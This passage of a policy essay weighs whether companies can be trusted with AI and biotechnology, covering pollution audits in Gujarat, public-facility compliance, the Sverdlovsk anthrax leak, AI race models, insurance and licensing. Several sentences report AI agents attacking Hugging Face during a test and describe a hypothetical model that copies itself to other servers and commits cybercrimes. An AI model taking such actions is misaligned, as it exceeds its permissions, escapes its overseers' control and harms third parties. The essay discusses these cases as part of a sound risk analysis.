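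More inspections do not always help either. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan describe an experiment with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. The regulator doubled the rate of inspections at a group of factories and assigned the extra visits at random, but compliance rose only slightly. The researchers argue that this was because inspectors already used their own judgment to visit the worst polluters, so the random visits found few extreme cases.

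### Auditors whom the polluter does not choose

The same four economists ran a more successful experiment in Gujarat, which they reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Gujarat required factories with high pollution potential to have an outside auditor measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Each factory chose and paid its auditor, so an auditor who reported high emissions risked losing the client.

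The sample was 473 factories. About half of them, chosen at random, came under new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned an auditor at random, so the factory had no choice.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee.
- Other technicians revisited some of the factories and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in exhaust gas. Repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many auditors had reported figures just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied.

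The factories then cut their pollution by an average of about 0.2 standard deviations, a moderate amount. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which the regulator was most likely to punish, so honest reports seem to have worked by making punishment more likely.

Because the researchers assigned factories to the new rules at random, this trial is the strongest evidence available on how a change in oversight affects polluters. It cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, since the factories got all four together. It also covered only one Indian state, where the regulator had the power to close factories. The trial may also help explain why Responsible Care's outside audits achieved so little.

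### Public plants under the same rules

None of these studies compares companies with organisations that have no shareholders. Konisky and Teodoro made that comparison among American facilities that provide the same services under the same environmental laws. Their data covered 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. Federal, state, local or tribal governments owned 11% of the power plants, 18% of the hospitals and most of the water utilities.

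Public power plants and hospitals were 9% more likely than similar private ones to be out of compliance with the Clean Air Act, and 20% more likely to be "high-priority" violators, the most serious category. In a typical year, about 11 of every 100 facilities were out of compliance and 5 were high-priority violators. Konisky and Teodoro estimate that public ownership added roughly one facility per 100 to each figure. Public water utilities had 14% more health violations than private ones, such as excess contaminants, and 29% more failures to test the water or report the results.

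Regulators were also about 20% less likely to fine a power plant or hospital that had broken the Clean Air Act if a government owned it. The differences in other penalties were small and not statistically significant.

The deterrence condition, though designed for firms, helps explain this. A public agency also gains from a violation, because it avoids asking voters or politicians for the money to comply. The expected penalty is lower because regulators are reluctant to punish a fellow agency, and any fine comes from taxpayers. Teodoro and Konisky (2015), in *Environmental Regulation*, point out that the EPA could hardly threaten to put the US Navy out of business. An agency that loses in court may also get relief from the legislature. The Tennessee Valley Authority, the power company Durant studied, lost a series of court decisions over a dam that violated the Endangered Species Act, and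 Congress then exempted the dam.

The results do not show that private ownership is always cleaner. When Konisky and Teodoro added every other kind of facility in the Clean Air Act data, the difference between public and private facilities was no longer statistically significant, perhaps because the facilities had so little in common. Public hospitals may serve poorer areas and have less money for equipment, and controlling for local income can only partly correct for this. Many private American hospitals are charities, so comparing them with public hospitals does not isolate the effect of profit. The study counted violations, which are only a rough measure of the harm a facility does.

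Konisky advised against treating the results as a simple argument for privatisation, noting that it can reduce accountability and lead to overspending on infrastructure, according to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations*. The safest conclusion is that public ownership did not improve these facilities' compliance with the law.

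### Anthrax from a Soviet military laboratory

Researchers can learn little about rare disasters from statistics on routine violations, and the disasters themselves are too few to analyze statistically, so they have to study individual cases. The clearest case involving a government and dangerous biology occurred in April 1979, when a military facility in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, released anthrax spores into the air. At least 66 people died. The Soviet Union had already ratified a treaty banning biological weapons, which took effect in 1975.

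Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated hospital records. In 1992 Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military had been responsible. Matthew Meselson, Jeanne Guillemin and colleagues visited the city and published *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* in 1994. They mapped where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip that ran south from the facility to the edge of the city, and farm animals had died farther along the same line. The strip matched the direction of the wind shortly before the outbreak, which contaminated meat would not explain.

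The cause of the leak is less certain. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet weapons programme, wrote that workers had removed a clogged filter and that the next shift started the machinery without replacing it. He was not there and heard the story from others. If his account is true, the leak came from an ordinary mistake, like those at companies that lost track of engineered maize.

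The Sverdlovsk facility had no shareholders, customers or competitors, and its government still concealed the accident for 13 years. Secrecy disabled the other restraints even more completely than at DuPont, because no victim could sue the army and no newspaper could print the documents. Like the corporate cases, Sverdlovsk is known because it went wrong, so it can't show how often government laboratories have lethal leaks and long cover-ups. It does show that both can happen without a profit motive.

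### Whether profit is the cause

This kind of harm can therefore occur without a profit motive. Public agencies also want to save money, meet deadlines and avoid embarrassment, and these aims can conflict with safety much as the pursuit of profit can. Anyone who distrusts companies because they seek profit would have to explain why the public power plants and hospitals did no better.

But profit can still be one of the causes. The *Bestfoods* ruling lowered what pollution might cost companies without making them any greedier, and they did less to prevent it. A company that didn't care about money would have had no reason to respond. Akey and Appel also found a larger effect, about 17%, at plants whose parent companies were listed on the stock market, and it was concentrated where executives' pay rewarded risk-taking. They caution that companies in these subgroups differed in other ways too.

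The evidence fits the narrower claim that profit pushes a company towards harm when someone else will bear the consequences, and towards care when the company will. The reactors in Hausman's study became safer under owners who stood to lose more from a shutdown. The first premise of the argument against trusting companies still holds, because it concerns only harm that is profitable under weak rules. The second premise, that frontier developers also seek profit, matters less to the argument than it seems to, since a government laboratory with equally weak oversight would be open to much the same objection.

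This weakens the case for public ownership as a remedy. Companies are also easier to penalize than public agencies. A regulator can fine a company without taking the money from taxpayers, and can usually close it without ending an essential public service. The profit motive that leads a company to cut corners also makes it respond to penalties, provided someone detects the violation and the penalty exceeds the gain.

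## Whether the argument carries over to AI and biotechnology developers

The eight cases differ widely in how quickly anyone could detect the harm and hold the company accountable for it. The delays in the table start from the company's decision where that decision has a clear date.

| Case | Who bore the harm | Who held the information | Delay before any penalty | Could the firm pay? | Who could have stopped it |
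|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DuPont and PFOA | Workers and neighbours | DuPont and 3M | 21 years | Yes | DuPont, or EPA if it had seen the files |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Passengers, crews, airlines and Boeing | Some of Boeing's staff | 3 years to the grounding, 5 to the fine | Yes | Boeing or the FAA |
| Chemical makers and nuclear operators | Workers and neighbours | Chemical makers alone, but INPO inspected reactors | Over 4 years after Bhopal, immediate for a reactor shutdown | Not for the worst accidents | Regulators, with INPO's help for reactors |
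| Engineered crops | Farmers and food companies | The company, then anyone with a genetic test | Up to 5 years | The large firms could | The company, USDA or EPA |
| DNA synthesis | Nobody so far, but the public in an outbreak | Each supplier, for its own orders | None, since screening was voluntary | Not for an outbreak | Each supplier, for its own orders |
| xAI's turbines | People living nearby | Anyone who flew over the site | None after 16 months | Yes | EPA, Mississippi or a court |
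| AI developers' promises | Nobody so far, but the public in a disaster | The developers | None for breaking a promise | Not for a catastrophe | The developers, and since August 2026 the EU |
| AI agent break-ins | Hugging Face, Australian agencies and others | Mostly the developers | None known | Yes | The developers |

In nearly every case the company had facts that outsiders lacked. xAI's turbines were the exception, and they kept running in plain view.

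### Harm that paid and harm that backfired

In some of these cases, causing harm was profitable. DuPont's shareholders gained even after the settlements, and xAI probably gained too. A larger or faster penalty can change such decisions by making the harm less profitable.

In other cases the harm also badly hurt the company. Boeing expected to lose more than $18 billion, Aventis gave up StarLink, and the accident at Three Mile Island cost the reactor's owner more than it cost the public. Higher penalties do little in these cases. If managers put the chance of a disaster at 1 in 100,000, an $18 billion loss has an expected cost of $180,000, and doubling the loss adds only another $180,000. Boeing needed someone outside the programme who knew that MCAS relied on one sensor and had the power to delay the plane.

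Frontier developers could go wrong in either way. Skipping a safety test might be profitable if it brings a release forward by a month. OpenAI gained nothing from the agent break-ins and lost weeks of training. Defenders of the developers argue that neither pattern applies, because the developers would themselves suffer in a catastrophe, customers and insurers will pay for safety, and the developers are few, closely watched and led by people who worry about the risk.

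### A stake in avoiding catastrophe

DuPont's headquarters were hundreds of miles from the water it contaminated. Unlike managers in most of the earlier cases, those at an AI company could not rely on distance to protect them from a pandemic or the loss of a power grid, so they have a personal reason to prevent such disasters.

Sam Altman and Dario Amodei have both continued to build more powerful models despite acknowledging that AI could cause a catastrophe. Trout (2025) notes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that Altman has described the worst case as "lights out for all of us" and that Amodei once put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation at 10–25%. Leaders who believe that whoever wins the AI race will decide humanity's future also have a strong reason to want to win.

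Boeing and OpenAI both show that a large stake in safety is not enough if the people in charge do not see the danger. Trout adds that competition may favor developers that underestimate the risk. If all developers estimate it with some error, the one most willing to move fast is likely to be the one that has underestimated it most. Developers would discover that mistake if accidents were frequent, but catastrophes are too rare to teach them in time.

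The judgment-proof problem depends on the size of the disaster. Trout asked whether developers could pay $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. In mid-2025 he thought that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could, that many start-ups could not, and that OpenAI and Anthropic might be able to if their investors kept supporting them. Both companies have since grown much larger. By September 2026 OpenAI was seeking funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports* (2026).

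This makes a $20 billion bill less of a threat, but a catastrophe could cost far more. A valuation also reflects what investors expect the company to earn, not money set aside for victims, and much of it could vanish the day after a disaster that the company caused.

Fines and lawsuits cannot deter a harm that nobody would survive to punish. In the deterrence condition, the chance of being caught would be zero, so the expected penalty would also be zero, however large the legal fine.

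The company's leaders would still want to stay alive, but that gives other people only limited protection. Suppose a founder would accept a 1% risk of death for a chance to transform the world. Mountaineers accept similar risks, but they endanger only themselves. If the founder's project puts all eight billion people at the same risk, the expected death toll is 80 million, and nearly everyone at risk had no say in the decision.

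Penalties for smaller accidents could indirectly reduce the risk of irreversible harm. Trout expects precautions against insurable catastrophes to make worse ones less likely, to the extent that they share causes. But the only direct protection against irreversible harm is prevention, so Thomas wants tests before release and "circuit-breaker mechanisms" that can halt a dangerous model.

### What customers will pay for

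A business does not want a chatbot that insults its customers or invents refund policies, so a safer model can be worth more to it. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, analyses how strongly this encourages a model provider to invest in safety when several competing firms build products on its model. In one example, the firms are travel agencies with AI chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses reputation or pays a penalty, but the provider suffers no direct loss.

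The companies make their decisions in this order:

1. The provider chooses how much to invest in the model's safety.
2. Each agency negotiates its own fee with the provider.
3. Each agency chooses how much safety training to add for its own use.
4. The agencies compete for customers.

Tsoy solves the model backwards from the last step, because each company makes its choice with the later ones in mind. An agency's cost for each unit it sells, leaving out the fee, is

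cost = a + b ÷ (k + n^ρ)^β

Here k is the agency's own safety investment and n is the provider's, both measured in training examples, with the model's baseline safety included in n. The parameter a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and b measures how much imperfect safety adds to it. A higher β means extra training reduces accidents faster. ρ lies between 0 and 1 because the provider's general examples suit the agency's work less well than the agency's own.

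Each agency raises the model's safety to a target that depends on how much accidents cost the agency. If the target is 100 units and the provider contributes 60, the agency adds 40. If the provider contributes 80, the agency adds only 20, and the product is no safer than before. The provider's extra spending makes the product safer only if it brings the provider's contribution above the agency's target.

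The agencies have a strong incentive to invest in safety, since one with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from the others. They generally spend more than would maximise the industry's total profits, because part of each agency's gain is another's loss. However, more competition does not always improve safety, because it also reduces profits, which can leave the agencies with less reason to invest.

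The provider may invest too little because its fees return only part of the benefit. Suppose an improvement costs the provider $20 million and would be worth $3 million to each of ten agencies. The total benefit is $30 million, so the improvement is worth making. But if the provider can collect only half of that in fees, it receives $15 million and loses $5 million. The agencies would gain by jointly covering the loss, but each negotiates separately, after the provider has decided whether to invest.

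In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard never reduces safety, though a very strict one could drive the provider out of the market. A mild standard for the provider may achieve little, because the agencies can respond by doing less. Subsidies can raise investment without cutting profits, but someone has to pay for them. These results assume perfect enforcement, which few of the regulators in the eight cases achieved.

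A frontier developer that sells access to its models is in the provider's position, so it may do less to prevent even ordinary errors than its customers would collectively pay for. Tsoy expressly leaves out catastrophic risks. The incentive to prevent those is weaker still, because an agency will pay to avoid embarrassing chatbots but has little reason to pay to protect strangers from a rare disaster.

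Trout makes a similar distinction between accidents that harm customers and those that harm outsiders. His example of a catastrophe the market could not prevent is a hypothetical model that copies itself to other servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, though they did much less damage than the model in Trout's example. Customers could not have prevented the attack by choosing a safer product, because the agents were not working for a customer.

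### When insurers would enforce care

Insurance could turn an unlikely loss into an annual bill. Suppose an insurer charges $2 billion a year, or 10%, for $20 billion of cover, and offers to reduce the rate to 8% if the developer adds a safeguard. The developer would save $400 million a year. Even managers who thought a disaster almost impossible would then have a reason to add the safeguard, a reason Boeing's managers lacked.

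But insurance also gives a company less to lose from an accident. Economists call this moral hazard. According to Trout, insurance makes a company safer only if the insurer's checks and conditions outweigh that effect. This is most likely under the following conditions:

- A few large policies cover the risk. People in the industry told him that policies above about $100 million get much more attention.
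- The insurer specialises in the industry. Ideally it is a mutual, meaning that the companies it insures own it and share its losses.
- The insurer has few competitors, so that rivals cannot benefit from safety research it paid for.
- The law assigns liability clearly and strictly. Otherwise an insurer may find it cheaper to help clients avoid blame, as some cyber insurers do by hiring lawyers who bury damaging information.
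- Harm appears soon after the mistake. Insurers struggled with asbestos because victims fell ill decades after exposure.
- Insurers can at least imagine the accident. They have priced nuclear risks reasonably well, but the attacks of 11 September 2001 took them by surprise.

Frontier AI meets the condition about size, since a few large developers would buy most of the cover. It meets the other conditions poorly, because the law is unsettled, experience of serious accidents is scarce, and some of the worst risks may be ones nobody has thought of. Existing policies almost certainly exclude failures of critical infrastructure and war-like acts. New insurers sell cover for AI mistakes, but so far only for small and medium accidents.

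A developer that underestimates the risk, or expects bankruptcy to limit its losses, also has little reason to buy enough insurance. Trout therefore wants the government to require it. He has an interest in the idea because he works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurer, though his employer did not fund the research. He argues against that interest when he says there is much less reason to require insurance for the everyday accidents that AI insurers already cover.

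The record elsewhere is mixed. Studies that Trout cites found that insurance reduced serious leaks from storage tanks, and that compulsory insurance made drilling companies more careful. But Three Mile Island's operator had liability insurance before the accident, from a specialist insurer that makes serious efforts to inspect plants. Thomas points out that cyber insurers took decades to improve their clients' security, and did so mainly by insisting on old precautions such as installing software updates. Insurers can enforce precautions that experts already understand, but are less likely to discover the right ones for a technology whose developers are still looking for them.

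### Few developers, closely watched

Frontier AI has few developers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 programmes in 37 countries working on artificial general intelligence, but most could not afford to compete today. Thomas expects an industry body for frontier AI to have about a dozen members. That is fewer than INPO had when nuclear operators founded it, and a smaller group can monitor its members more easily.

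However, INPO had few companies to oversee and could also punish a careless one. Trout recounts that INPO once passed damaging information to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which led to the dismissal of a plant owner's chief executive. The AI developers' Frontier Model Forum has no comparable sanction.

Outsiders also see less of AI companies than INPO's inspectors see of reactors. Reporters cover the developers constantly but cannot watch a training run. OpenAI invited the reviewers of the Hugging Face attack and set the limits on their work. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised embedded evaluators, who could narrow this gap if they have broad access and can publish what they find.

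Developers share a fate to some extent. Trout warns that an "AI Three Mile Island" could turn the public against the whole industry, including its careful companies. But a government that considers AI vital may rescue developers after an accident instead of shutting them down. The US government has already taken xAI's side in court, partly because the military uses its model.

A shared fate led nuclear operators to inspect one another, but it can also encourage companies to hide problems from the public. After Three Mile Island, the plant's owner sued the manufacturer, and the case began to reveal bad practices at both companies. The two companies settled abruptly under pressure from other nuclear operators, who feared more bad publicity.

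The last condition for INPO's success was a regulator that could close a plant. The European Commission can order the withdrawal of a dangerous model from the EU, but American law gives no agency equivalent power over frontier models. Like nuclear operators, frontier AI developers are few and partly exposed to the consequences of one another's failures, but they lack the sanctions that made peer pressure work at INPO.

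Leaders who worry about the risk are better than leaders who don't, but good intentions do not remove the problem. Philosophers call one version of it the unilateralist's curse. Suppose each developer honestly tries to judge whether a powerful system is safe to release, and has a 5% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous one. If ten developers face the same decision and make independent mistakes, the chance that at least one of them releases it is

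1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

A single mistaken developer can release something harmful even if the other nine hold back. The developers' errors would probably overlap because they use similar tests, which would lower the chance that at least one of them makes this mistake. They could also lower it by sharing their doubts before a release.

### The race to finish first

Competition can make even a worried developer take risks. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model several teams that race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow it down, so its score is

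score = c − s

The team with the highest score wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The other teams' precautions make no difference once they have lost.

Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

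Suppose team A has a capability of 0.9, team B has 0.6, and both know this. If A takes every precaution, its score is −0.1, and B can beat it by choosing a safety level of 0.69. A therefore lowers its own safety until B has nothing to gain by undercutting it, which happens at

s = (0.9 − 0.6) ÷ e

When e is 1, A chooses a safety level of 0.3 and has a 70% chance of causing a disaster. When e is 0.5, A chooses 0.6 and the chance falls to 40%. A has the better team and would prefer to be careful, but takes a large risk because B is close behind.

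The next table uses the paper's formulas to give the average chance of disaster when μ is 1.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | All teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity raise the risk in these examples, and so does knowledge of the teams' capabilities. When teams know nothing about any capability, including their own, each chooses the safety level μ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1, where n is the number of teams. Under this rule, two teams with an enmity of 0.5 take every precaution.

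These percentages depend heavily on the assumption that a team can make up for a lack of skill by giving up safety, so they are not forecasts. When skill matters more (a higher μ), a team gains less by skipping precautions, and the risk falls. The result also assumes a single large prize and teams that would much rather win than see a rival succeed. If several developers can prosper together, or if safety work makes a model more useful, the pressure to skip precautions is weaker.

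The model also leaves out regulators, customers and insurers who might restrain the teams, small accidents they might learn from, and agreements. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) describes a race in which an unsafe team may be found out and lose its whole benefit. Suppose two teams would split a market equally, but one could take two thirds of it by cutting corners. Cutting corners would leave that team worse off on average if the chance of exposure were above 25%. The risk of exposure can deter it without any fine, because customers refuse to use an exposed team's product.

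*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives a different answer about secrecy than Armstrong and colleagues did. It models two firms that choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. In this model, a high risk rules out perpetual racing, but hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses once and cannot respond to its rivals. Real developers make repeated decisions, so the newer result is probably the better guide to whether they could agree to slow down. Neither result is a reason to keep regulators uninformed, since regulators are not in the race.

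*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some experimental support for the basic idea. People playing a simplified race responded to what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. Players in a game are only a rough guide to how companies with boards and safety teams behave. But Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its promise to pause, and Thomas writes that OpenAI responded to competition by spending less time testing models before release.

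The pauses of 2026 count against the most pessimistic version of the model, in which teams take almost no precautions. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days without waiting for its rivals to do the same. But a developer loses little of its lead in a short pause, and nobody has yet seen what a leading developer would do if safety required it to stop for a year.

### Biotechnology's many small companies

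In advanced biotechnology, the largest drug companies have substantial assets and need official approval for what they sell. But a small company or a university laboratory can also do dangerous work without a data centre that costs billions. ProdiGene and Advanced Genetic Sciences were both small firms. The race model also fits biotechnology less well than AI, because most biotechnology companies are not competing for a single prize.

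Peer pressure weakens as an industry divides into smaller companies. In the earlier nuclear example, 50 companies shared a $100 billion stake, and each gained $2 million a year from a safeguard at one plant. If 5,000 companies shared the same stake, each would gain only $20,000 a year, which might not pay for one inspection of another company's laboratory. A small company is also less likely to know what the others are doing.

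Liability is also weaker for a small firm, because the level of harm at which it can no longer pay the damages is much lower. Insurers have less reason to visit a small firm, since Trout finds that they usually give small policies standard terms and little individual attention. Nor does insurance address deliberate misuse, because nobody can insure an attack they intend to carry out.

The argument against relying on companies' restraint is therefore stronger for biotechnology in one respect. A frontier AI regulator might have to watch a dozen developers, whereas safety in biology depends on thousands of organisations, many of them little known. But most of them buy DNA and equipment from a much smaller number of suppliers. The main advantage of compulsory DNA screening is that a government can check those suppliers without inspecting every customer. Benchtop synthesizers reduce that advantage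 because they let customers make DNA themselves.

### Remedies and their weaknesses

Each remedy follows from a different view of what goes wrong.

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Companies do not pay for the harm they cause | The company may be bankrupt, or nobody may be left to sue |
| Compulsory insurance | A remote loss does not affect today's budget | Insurers have little data and cannot cover the worst losses |
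| Licensing | Penalties come too late | The regulator knows less than the company |
| Supervised industry body | Careful companies lose business to careless ones | A few powerful members could control it |
| Public ownership | Shareholders profit from cutting corners | Public agencies also break safety rules |

Strict liability is the simplest option. Victims don't have to prove carelessness, which is difficult when the developer holds the evidence and nobody agrees on what proper care is. It suits harms like DuPont's, where a company profits by harming others and can pay for the damage. Thomas objects that developers will ignore any damage from a catastrophe beyond what they could pay. One proposed solution is to award extra damages after a "near miss", a smaller accident that could have been much worse. Thomas doubts that legislators or courts could define a near miss quickly enough, though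 the Hugging Face attack looks like a good candidate.

Compulsory insurance would do more to influence managers who underestimate a risk, but its effect would depend on its design. Trout warns against a requirement that covers many companies and small accidents, with limits of around $100 million and generous exclusions. Insurers would then compete on price and learn from accidents as they happened. He would instead require only a few major developers to buy cover, and only for catastrophes, preferably through one mutual insurer. He would also bar pure captives, which are insurers owned by the company they insure, because the risk would in effect stay with the company. Someone else would still have to bear losses above about $20 billion.

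Under licensing, a company needs permission before it trains or releases a dangerous system. Of these remedies, licensing most directly addresses harms that nobody could compensate, because the regulator can refuse permission. For biotechnology, licences for DNA suppliers and the riskiest laboratories would also reach firms that are too small to fear a lawsuit. But a regulator that lacks information can approve something dangerous, as the FAA did when it approved the 737 MAX without knowing the facts that mattered. A regulator would need its own tests, direct access to a company's models or laboratories, and staff who could understand the results. Thomas adds that government pay makes it hard to recruit such people, and that AI changes faster than the law.

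He would solve those problems with his supervised industry body, modeled on FINRA. Developers would help write the rules, and their fees would pay for expert staff at market wages. Minor rule changes, such as an updated test, could take effect immediately, though the government agency could reverse them. Major changes would take months. If a model scored too high on a test of dangerous biological knowledge, its developer would have to complete further tests before releasing it.

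This remedy deals best with the race, because every developer would face the same delay. But it also gives a lot of influence to the companies whose judgment is in doubt, and FINRA failed to catch the fraudster Bernie Madoff. Thomas replies that a dozen developers would be easier to watch than thousands of brokers, and that the companies already influence policy through private lobbying. He is probably right that his plan would improve on voluntary promises. Whether it would be better than a well-staffed licensing agency depends mostly on whether the government would overrule the industry when it mattered.

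Public ownership would remove the shareholders, but Konisky and Teodoro's study of power plants, hospitals and water utilities suggests that it would not by itself improve compliance. A better argument for public ownership is that a single national project would end the race between companies in that country. In the race model, Armstrong and colleagues found that merging teams usually lowers the risk. The race between countries would continue, however, and governments may be more hostile to one another than companies are. A government that owned the only project would also be regulating itself, as the Soviet Union was at Sverdlovsk.
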